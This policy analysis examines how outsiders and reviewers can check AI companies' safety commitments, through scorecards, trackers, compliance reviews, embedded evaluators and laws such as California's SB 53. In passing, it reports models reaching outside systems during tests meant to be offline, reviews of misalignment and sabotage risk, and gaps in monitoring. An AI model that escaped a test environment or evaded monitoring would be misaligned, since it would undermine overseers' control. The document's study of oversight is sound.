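The average score was 53%. Apple signed at least ten months after the others, so it had much less time to publish anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. A little of that gap comes from the scoring method, because membership alone could earn a company two of the 30 points.

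Scores varied even more between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

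The abstract gives 17% for protecting model weights, but the complete grid of scores gives 23%. The figures differ because the researchers list Palantir among eleven companies with a score of zero, while the grid gives it full marks. The tables here follow the grid because it reproduces the 53% average. The three disputed cells, out of 480, change the result for the weakest area by six points. Readers can find this discrepancy only because Wang and colleagues published every score, and more graders should do the same.

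Anthropic's 92% is also less impressive than it looks, because companies that don't make sound or images got full credit for marking them. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way, and without those points it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. Yet some companies that largely don't develop models got zero for failing to show how they protect model weights. It would have been better to treat both cases as "not applicable" and leave them out of the average.

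A zero records only a lack of public proof, so it covers different situations. Adobe got a zero for security against theft because the scorers found nothing about it. It also got a zero for red-teaming its image generator, because it said it had done this internally but not which risks it tested for. Anthropic probably doesn't let all its staff copy its model weights, but it got a zero for limiting access because it described tools for managing access to its systems without saying specifically that they restricted access to the weights.

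Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues defend judging the other seven commitments by published evidence too, because the companies made them in public and say they support transparency. That is a fair reason to criticise a company for staying silent, but silence doesn't break a commitment that didn't require publication. Their results are best read as a measure of how much each company has publicly shown it did.

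A score of one can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for constructive steps and subtracted nothing for contrary behaviour. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, even though the researchers note that the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

Wang and colleagues collected their evidence once, so their scores don't cover 2025 or 2026. They praise Anthropic for publishing a page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about it. Such a page would make the assessment easier to repeat because it saves outsiders most of the search, although they still have to check whether the actions match the promises.

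### Four trackers and their methods

Several organisations follow AI companies over a longer period, with rather different methods.

| Tracker | Method | A finding | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's comparison of frameworks | Records which of nine elements each framework includes | Four of twelve frameworks lack conditions for halting development | Latest edition December 2025 |
| The Midas Project's Watchtower | Looks for changed or broken policies and publishes an analysis of each | OpenAI's missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Active in 2026 |
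| AI Lab Watch | One person scored companies on actions they could take | xAI's dropped table of thresholds | Unmaintained since September 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute's index | Seven experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators | Four companies' weaker pledges to pause | Latest edition July 2026 |

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is a good place to start because it quotes the relevant passages from companies' policies side by side, without judging whether the companies follow them. But it goes out of date quickly. The December 2025 edition describes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later. Readers can also disagree about whether a policy contains a given element. METR does not list xAI among the companies with conditions for halting development, while the SaferAI researchers gave xAI's policy a joint top score on that element.

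The Midas Project comes closest to following the six steps above, because it starts from a particular promise and compares it with what the company did. It has caught problems at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. But it is an advocacy group that chooses which cases to pursue, and on-time reports don't get written up, so its list can't show how often companies keep their promises.

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch alone and replaced its scorecard with a more detailed one in 2025. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman admitted to not feeling great about the numbers and mostly regarded the site as a collection of information. It is still useful as a collection for the period it covers. Stein-Perlman also posted a notice that the site was no longer maintained. Without that notice, a reader in 2026 could easily have taken the lack of new entries to mean that the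 companies had stopped misbehaving.

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since late 2024. For the latest, it gathered public material up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey about matters they hadn't disclosed. Seven reviewers then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

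These grades combine how safe a company's practices are, how open it is, and whether it keeps its commitments. A good grade therefore doesn't mean that a company keeps its commitments. Anthropic came first in the same edition that criticised it, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for weakening or abandoning pledges to pause, and the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse that change. Readers can't recalculate the grades with different weights, because each reviewer chose how to weight the evidence and the individual grades are confidential.

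The index does get attention. Axios based the headline of its 2026 article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, on the finding about weakened commitments, not on the rankings. In the climate study, journalists mostly reported what firms had disclosed about themselves, so a tracker that gives them another source is valuable. But the index is too slow for checking deadlines. Anthropic had dropped its pause promise in February, more than four months before the index came out.

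The Midas Project is the best of the four to check first for whether a company met a particular commitment. If it hasn't covered that commitment, you will usually have to check the public record yourself.

### What stays out of sight

Outsiders can check whether a company has kept a commitment to publish something. They can sometimes check commitments attached to a public release, as with GPT-5.3-Codex. But they can check very little about security or about models that a company uses only internally.

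In July 2026, after an incident involving unreleased OpenAI models, people outside the company argued over whether one of the models had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack ability. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at that level before development can continue. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the model had met the criteria, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. The founder of the Midas Project thought that the model had met them on a plain reading. They may well have been right, but they had only accounts of what the model had done. They did not have the test results or a list of the safeguards in place, and the framework gave them no way to demand either.

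Security commitments are harder to check in one respect, because a company has good reason to withhold details. But Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of their security indicators using public documents, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger. That would show that a safeguard exists on paper, but checking whether it worked on a given day requires access to the logs.

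When the public record doesn't show whether a commitment was met, the honest verdict is "undetermined", with a note of what evidence would settle it and who has that evidence. "No evidence of compliance" would also be true, but most readers would take it to mean "missed".

### Why raw counts of misses mislead

It is tempting to count each company's broken promises and rank the companies by the total. But an outsider can count only the misses that leave public evidence, so the total depends on three things:

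visible misses = commitments made × share missed × share of misses that outsiders can detect.

A company can reduce the total by keeping its promises, but also by making fewer of them or publishing less.

Suppose two companies make 20 commitments each. Company A publishes evidence on all of them, showing that it kept 18 and missed 2. Company B publishes evidence on only 5, showing that it kept 4 and missed 1. B may also have missed any number of the other 15, so an outsider can tell only that it missed between 1 and 16 of its commitments, or 5% to 80%, while A missed exactly 10%. A raw count of known misses would still make B look twice as good as A.

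The public knows about Anthropic's three-day delay in testing, its neglected physical controls and its discontinued oversight process because Anthropic disclosed them. A company that had the same lapses but never reviewed its own compliance would have a cleaner public record.

The climate study suggests that journalists can make this worse. FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear were the only failed firms that made the news, and all three were among the 26 of 88 failed firms that had admitted the failure in their own reports. If admitting failure had no effect on coverage, the chance of all three coming from that group would be only about 2%. They were also large firms, which may partly explain the coverage. FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares then did 4% to 6% worse than expected over about two weeks, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two firms can't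 prove much about share prices, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish firms that admit failure more than those that hide it.

Scorecards often favor companies that disclose more. Wang and colleagues gave points only for what companies had published, and the Future of Life Institute devotes 10 of its 37 indicators to information sharing. A company that discloses a lot will therefore tend to look good on a scorecard and bad on a list of broken promises, even if it behaves no differently from other companies.

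The simplest correction is to publish the undetermined cases along with the misses, and to give the range they allow. If *m* is the number of known misses, *u* the number of undetermined cases and *n* the number of commitments that have fallen due, the share missed lies between

*m* ÷ *n* and (*m* + *u*) ÷ *n*.

For the climate targets, the miss rate is between 8.5% and 39%. The width of the range depends on how much the firms left undisclosed, and a firm can narrow it only by disclosing more. A company that publishes a miss moves one case from *u* to *m*, which raises the bottom of its range but does not change the top. If graders ranked companies by the top of the range, admitting a miss would not hurt a company's ranking, and proving that it had kept a promise would improve it.

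A company may have good reasons for secrecy, for example if its commitments are mostly about security. To avoid being harsh on such a company, a grader can rank only the duties that public evidence could settle and list the rest separately for a reviewer with inside access.

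## Reviewing compliance from inside the company

In a third-party compliance review, an independent body examines whether a company followed its own safety framework. The reviewer can see internal records, so it can often judge compliance on security duties and unreleased models, which outsiders usually can't.

A company may find problems just by preparing to share records with an outsider. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be offline. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff came across in August while assembling files to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million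 transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

This was only one case, and it wasn't a compliance review. But Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields that found employees tended to do better work when they expected an audit. They add that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers.

### Six choices

Homewood and colleagues divide planning a review into six choices, with options ranging from a cheap first attempt to a thorough review. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises a third-party review of its "main procedural commitments". The last column of the table shows how many of the six choices Anthropic settles in that version.

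| Choice | Cheapest suggestion | Most thorough suggestion | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist | A third party |
| Evidence | Public statements, organisation charts, board minutes | All four tiers of evidence | Not specified |
| Method | Grade the framework's own sentences | A detailed list of controls | Not specified |
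| Disclosure | Announce that a review took place | Publish a summary and give details privately to governments and major customers | Not specified |
| After a failure | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas | Not specified |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months | "Approximately" annual |

No existing type of firm has all the skills a reviewer needs. The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) know how to run compliance reviews and keep secrets, but have little experience with the most advanced AI. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well, but in 2025 Homewood and colleagues found that these evaluators had never done a compliance review. A sensible compromise is for an accounting firm to hire an evaluator as a subcontractor. A law firm is another option, and attorney-client privilege might protect what it finds,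 though that would help the company more than the public.

The reviewer then needs evidence, which comes in four tiers:

- Structural evidence covers how the company says it governs itself, such as organisation charts and board minutes.
- Procedural evidence covers how it puts its policies into practice, such as internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational evidence covers what people do from day to day. The reviewer interviews staff, sits in on meetings or follows one task from start to finish.
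- Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them, such as test results and access logs.

The deeper tiers support firmer verdicts, but a leak from them would do more damage. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce the risk by recording every file a reviewer opens and by keeping the most sensitive ones in a supervised reading room. It can also limit reviewers to the evidence each commitment requires. For example, a reviewer can use the board's minutes to check whether the company kept a promise to report to the board quarterly, without access to the models.

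Cost is harder to solve, particularly for small companies, because some of it doesn't shrink with the scope of the review. Lawyers still have to vet documents, and managers still have to negotiate terms. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company appoint one person to deal with the reviewer and do an internal review first. A dated record of which commitments fell due and what the company did about each would probably save more time than either step.

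If the reviewer finds a failure, the company can carry on as before, or it can delay actions such as training or releasing a model until it has fixed the problem. Homewood and colleagues recommend that the company decide before the review which failures would delay which actions. They also mention that the company could count only the findings it agrees with. That would undo most of the benefit, since a company in a hurry to release a model will tend to disagree with any finding that would delay the release. It would be better to let the company publish its objection but still count the finding.

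Annual reviews give staff a deadline for fixing compliance problems, after which they may relax. A review before each major release prompts those fixes when they are most useful, but a slow reviewer could delay the launch, and problems could go unnoticed during a long gap between releases. Homewood and colleagues prefer annual reviews even for the most thorough version of the review they propose.

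### One sentence, five controls

Anthropic promises to "maintain a process" through which staff can report suspected breaches of its policy, anonymously or by name. An email address that nobody checks might satisfy the literal wording. A reviewer can make the promise testable by turning it into controls, which are specific policies, procedures or technical measures that are either in place or not. The grades in this table are based only on public evidence.

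| Control | Where the reviewer would look | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions tell staff how to report | The company's reporting policy | Yes |
| Every new employee gets the instructions within 30 days | Onboarding records | Unknown |
| The anonymous channel stores nothing that identifies the sender | System logs and a technical test | Unknown |
| A test report reaches someone who can investigate it within two working days | A trial run by the reviewer | Unknown |
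| At least 18 of 20 randomly chosen employees can explain how to report | Interviews | Unknown |

Anthropic gets its one "yes" because it published its internal reporting policy in March 2026. A reviewer with access could answer the other four.

Suppose the first four controls pass, but only 11 of the 20 employees know how to report. Anthropic could fairly object that it promised a process, not that staff would remember it. Controls can easily require more than the commitment does. They can also require less, because Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write them, and a company could write five easy ones. The company should therefore publish the list of controls before the review begins and mark which are essential.

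Homewood and colleagues accept that a review of vague commitments could become box-ticking, a common criticism of audits. One of their remedies is to have the reviewer list every commitment that was too vague to test. That list might be the most useful part of the review for someone drafting commitments.

A review can also be falsely reassuring when the controls are good, because reviewers usually check only a sample. Suppose staff filed 40 reports in a year and the company mishandled 4 of them. A reviewer who reads 10 at random has about a 30% chance of missing all 4. Reading 20 cuts that chance to about 5%. Reviewers should publish how many records they checked, since "no problems found" means much less after 10 than after 40.

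### Promised reviews and published ones

By mid-2025, when Homewood and colleagues cited the commitment, Anthropic had promised to commission a compliance review roughly once a year. On any ordinary reading, it should have commissioned at least one by December 2026. But as of late May 2026, its public log of policy updates listed no such review, although it did list the 2024 self-review and the posting of the staff reporting policy. G42 has also committed to commissioning compliance reviews, and none of its results seem to be public either.

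The verdict on both companies is "undetermined". Anthropic promised to commission a review, which it could do by signing a contract. It didn't promise to publish the result, name the reviewer or announce that a review had happened. If it skipped a year, nobody outside would see any difference, so the commitment that is supposed to reveal missed commitments could itself be missed in silence. Even the cheapest form of disclosure, a dated announcement that a review took place, would fix that. A fuller version might be:

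> By 31 January each year, Anthropic will name on its Responsible Scaling Policy page a compliance reviewer that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has approved. By 30 June, the reviewer will publish on its own website a verdict on every procedural commitment that fell due in the previous calendar year, along with the number of records it checked. Anthropic may remove confidential details but not a verdict. The reviewer will publish the number of removals and say whether they hide anything that affected a verdict. If the verdicts are not on the reviewer's website at 23:59 UTC on 30 June, Anthropic has missed this commitment.

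Anthropic would be held responsible if the reviewer was slow, which is a little unfair, but it could reduce that risk by hiring the reviewer early. Like Anthropic's promise, the clause covers only procedure, so a pass would not show whether the work was adequate. Procedure is still a reasonable place to start because procedural duties are the easiest to grade and the least dangerous to publish.

### Outside review of Risk Reports

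Anthropic has separate rules for outside review of its Risk Reports. The reviewer mostly assesses adequacy, meaning whether Anthropic's evidence and reasoning support its conclusions about risk.

A review is mandatory if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide that the redactions went that far. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review of any report, however capable the model is. This trigger is better because it doesn't depend on Anthropic reaching an awkward conclusion about its own model, but a review the trust requests may be private.

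Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and the trust must approve the choice. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people who do the work or their superiors. These people also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company.

The reviewer must receive the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it. Anthropic will then "ask" the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, so it keeps its promise by asking, even if the comments take six months. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and decided what to do about the models in it. Anthropic says it will try to work toward having the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

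In practice, Anthropic has gone well beyond these rules. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed misalignment risk and was published with an internal review and an independent one by METR. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised draft (METR, 2026). It later reviewed parts of both the February and August Risk Reports. Anthropic deserves credit for this, but it could stop these reviews at any time without breaking a promise. Williams and Freund raised this problem when they wrote that Anthropic would effectively be "grading its own homework". They suggested that it commit to working with outside reviewers, which would also encourage more organisations to take up the work.

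### What METR concluded in October

On 20 October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. They read only the internal version of the August report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

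The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Relying on the models' limited capabilities for reassurance is uncomfortable, because those limits are disappearing quickly.

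They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring. On this point at least, the public report comes close to meeting Anthropic's definition of "significantly redacted".

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes after its feedback and did not change their conclusions. This reflects well on Anthropic, but published reviews are generally hard to interpret when the company can veto them. If a company blocked the two worst reviews out of five, readers would see three fairly good ones and have no reason to suspect that any were missing.

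METR had better terms for the work it published on 5 November. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. In its study of AI research at Anthropic, METR used this right to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers still couldn't check the evidence, but they knew roughly how much was withheld.

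Reviewing a report quickly is also difficult. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after it. The 30-day request presumably didn't apply, because Anthropic hadn't classed any model as highly capable, but judging by those dates, 30 days would be tight for a serious review.

### Reports from staff

Employees are at the company all year, while an annual reviewer sees it for a few weeks, so some employees will know about a missed duty on the day it happens.

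Anthropic's policy lets staff choose who receives a report. The options must include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person who reported. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. The policy it published in March also lets staff ask informally whether something might be a breach, which should help people who aren't sure enough to accuse anyone.

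Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms, which forbid people to criticise a company, in a way that could discourage current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. If an agreement contains such a term, the person who signed it may still raise safety concerns and may disclose that the term exists. If the term were secret, the public could not tell whether someone who said nothing was satisfied with the company or had agreed not to criticise it.

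The weakest part is public disclosure. If Anthropic substantiates a report and the breach involves a material safety risk, it will promptly notify the board, but it only "may" tell anyone else. It could instead publish the number of reports it received and substantiated each quarter. A count of zero could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel, but after several zeros in a row, a reviewer would at least know to check which.

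Staff can report only what they can see. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance employees. Version 3.4 requires it to share them with at least 200, while the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic's reason is that the company is growing and some of the material is very sensitive. That is plausible, but the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the unredacted report.

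Employees also keep quiet, according to Homewood and colleagues, because they fear retaliation, want to keep their high salaries, and share in the gains when the company's value rises. Anonymity gives them limited protection, because if only three people knew about a skipped test, their manager can probably guess who reported it. A reviewer can get around some of this by interviewing many employees privately and asking them all the same questions, so that nobody stands out for having talked.

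### Evaluators with a desk in the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for months with access much like a staff member's. He wrote that they would check whether companies kept to their safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

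The case for embedding evaluators is strongest for problems that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. The danger can also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every model in use, and evaluators can't learn about those procedures by testing the model.

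When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team has company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This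 is a useful safeguard, but the public still may not learn what the employee said.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-like access, because OpenAI gives each assessor only selected resources for a particular project. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but worries that OpenAI is quietly replacing the stronger promise with the weaker one. If Altman's pledge had included a date and a list of systems, there would be less room to dispute whether OpenAI had kept it.

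Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and isn't independent enough. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's rules for reviewers exclude relatives and housemates but allow close friends.

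Gyges is right that embedded evaluators lack authority, since Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. A company could make ending it harder by promising to give 90 days' notice and publish its reason. The charge that evaluators lack independence is less convincing after October, when METR publicly called its host's evidence "far from adequate." But METR can be candid and still have no power to change anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

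So far, these evaluators mostly assess adequacy. Anthropic describes METR's job as risk assessment, and OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Amodei's pledge also covered commitments, and an evaluator who already works inside the company and has access to its systems could check with little extra effort whether last quarter's report reached the board. The company would have to give the evaluator a list of what fell due and ask for a published yes or no on each item. Apollo already does something similar, taking specific safety claims from the developer and trying to verify or refute each one.

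### Who pays the reviewer

A reviewer that depends on a company's fees has a reason to please it. Homewood and colleagues note that auditors want to keep large clients, and the pressure may be worse for small audit firms, which can depend on one client for much of their income. A firm that also sells the company other services has a further conflict of interest. Homewood and colleagues' main reply to these concerns is that companies tend to hire auditors with good reputations, which the auditors then want to protect. Reputation is a better safeguard for an accounting firm with thousands of clients than for an evaluator with four.

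METR avoids the problem at Anthropic by not charging for its work, but an evaluator that relies on donations may struggle to staff a team at every large developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one pilot study of the AI agents they use internally. Keeping people inside all four companies year-round would take far more staff.

Companies could instead pay into a common fund and have someone else assign the evaluators. No single company could then punish a harsh reviewer by dropping it. But an evaluator paid only by the fund would still depend on the industry, and Anthropic warns in its rules against reviewers whose success depends entirely on "Anthropic and similar companies". Public funding would avoid that dependence, but it would tie the work to a government's budget and priorities.

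Anthropic plans to address funding in the policy proposal due on 15 December 2026. In the meantime, a company that promises a review can publish who pays the reviewer, how much, and what else the reviewer sells to the company.

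## Making a missed commitment carry legal or financial consequences

A reviewer can establish that a company missed a commitment, but usually can't penalize the company for it, and neither can most other people. A safety framework on a company's website isn't normally a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it, so a court has no obvious reason to enforce it.

A legislature can make missed commitments carry legal consequences by requiring companies to follow whatever framework they publish. A state or a shareholder can sue a company for using its safety promises to mislead people. The company can also build a consequence into the commitment itself, such as a payment it owes if it misses the deadline.

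### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It covers companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its framework duties apply only to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The words "comply with" make an otherwise voluntary text legally binding. The company still decides most of what the framework contains, but the state can sue if the company doesn't follow it.

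A large developer must also:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments for each new frontier model no later than the moment it deploys the model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger
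- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law doesn't specify whether 100 days without a promised safeguard would count as one violation or 100.

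Some of the drafting is good, including the definition of deployment. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, whatever it calls the release. Under this definition, Google would have had trouble defending its publication of the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card 22 days after the "experimental" release. It could have claimed an exemption for access whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model, but that would be hard to argue for access by hundreds of millions of free users.

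The rule on revisions is weaker. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new text and a justification "within 30 days". It could therefore loosen a duty on 1 June, release a model on 2 June and tell the public on 1 July. The law doesn't settle whether the published version still binds the company in the meantime. A company can avoid this uncertainty by promising to publish changes 60 days before they take effect.

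SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the law, including by failing to follow its own framework, they can tell the Attorney General and the company may not retaliate. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

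SB 53 exempts the incident reports, the summaries on internal use and the whistleblower reports from public records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish annual totals, but with the companies' names removed. The Attorney General could therefore know about a missed commitment for years without the public hearing of it.

An earlier draft of the bill was stronger and would have required independent audits starting in 2030. A California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of this requirement among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

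### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is very similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

The main difference is the regulator, an office that New York is creating within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad. The state's Attorney General can also enforce some of the duties, as Davis Polk explains. The office could eventually write rules on how specific a company's framework has to be.

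The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act, which is binding. Signatories with the most capable models must write a safety and security framework, give it to the European Commission's AI Office, and log every change with a reason. They must also periodically assess whether they have followed the framework and list any instances where they haven't. This comes close to making companies grade themselves on their commitments every year, although the list goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

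| Law | In force | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services and Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

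The New York figures come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*.

Gallagher notes that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. At that rate, it would earn enough to cover a $1 million penalty in about 26 minutes, while a penalty of 3% of its revenue would be $600 million.

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California accepted a much narrower version, under which the state can let companies follow equivalent federal rules instead of its own, but only for incident reporting. A company that chooses this option breaks the California law if it then fails to meet the federal rules. That seems right, since a company can sign a commitment and still not keep it.

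The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, although the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* points out that the order can't override them by itself. In March 2026, the White House also recommended that federal legislation override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks. A drafter who wants a lasting consequence shouldn't depend entirely on a statute.

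### Two readings of OpenAI's cybersecurity clause

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out safeguards its Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance.

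The disputed clause is in a table in the OpenAI framework. For each level of capability, one column describes the associated risk and the next lists the safeguards. For a model rated "High" in cybersecurity, one entry in the safeguards column requires any "large-scale internal deployment" to have protections against a misaligned model that meet OpenAI's High standard.

That entry doesn't mention autonomy, but a sentence in the risk column begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" and describes models that could get around OpenAI's own controls. OpenAI applies the autonomy condition to the safeguard too, while the Midas Project doesn't.

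OpenAI's reading has some basis. If a risk arises only when a model can act alone for long periods, a safeguard against that risk has little purpose for a model that can't. The column heading also calls the safeguards "guidelines".

However, the safeguards column has its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", so OpenAI could easily have put the autonomy condition there. A stronger point against OpenAI is that the framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can make when it argues that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. This suggests that OpenAI was meant to argue a lack of autonomy in the safeguards report, not use it as a reason to skip the report.

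*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published ten months before the dispute, interpreted the clause as the Midas Project later did. But it qualified this interpretation with "probably", so at least one careful reader had already noticed a problem with the clause.

There is much less dispute about what OpenAI did. It monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it concedes in the system card that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the duty applied, OpenAI hadn't met it. The clause concerns large-scale internal use, so the breach would date from when that use began, possibly before the public release.

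If the duty depended on autonomy, the evidence on whether it applied is mixed. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The security firm Irregular, in *Model Evaluation*, found that the model completed none of its long attack scenarios and often lost track of what it was doing between stages, which supports OpenAI's judgement. But the US government's testers saw the model make progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of work.

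The Midas Project's reading of the clause is better, but the wording was loose enough for OpenAI to defend itself. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding seems to have followed. If the case had gone to court, good faith would have helped OpenAI only in part, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers what a company says about its compliance but not its failure to comply.

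A clearer clause would have taken two sentences:

> Once OpenAI treats a model as High in cybersecurity, no more than 100 of its staff may use the model until the Safety Advisory Group has signed a misalignment safeguards report on it. This applies whether or not the model can act autonomously over long periods.

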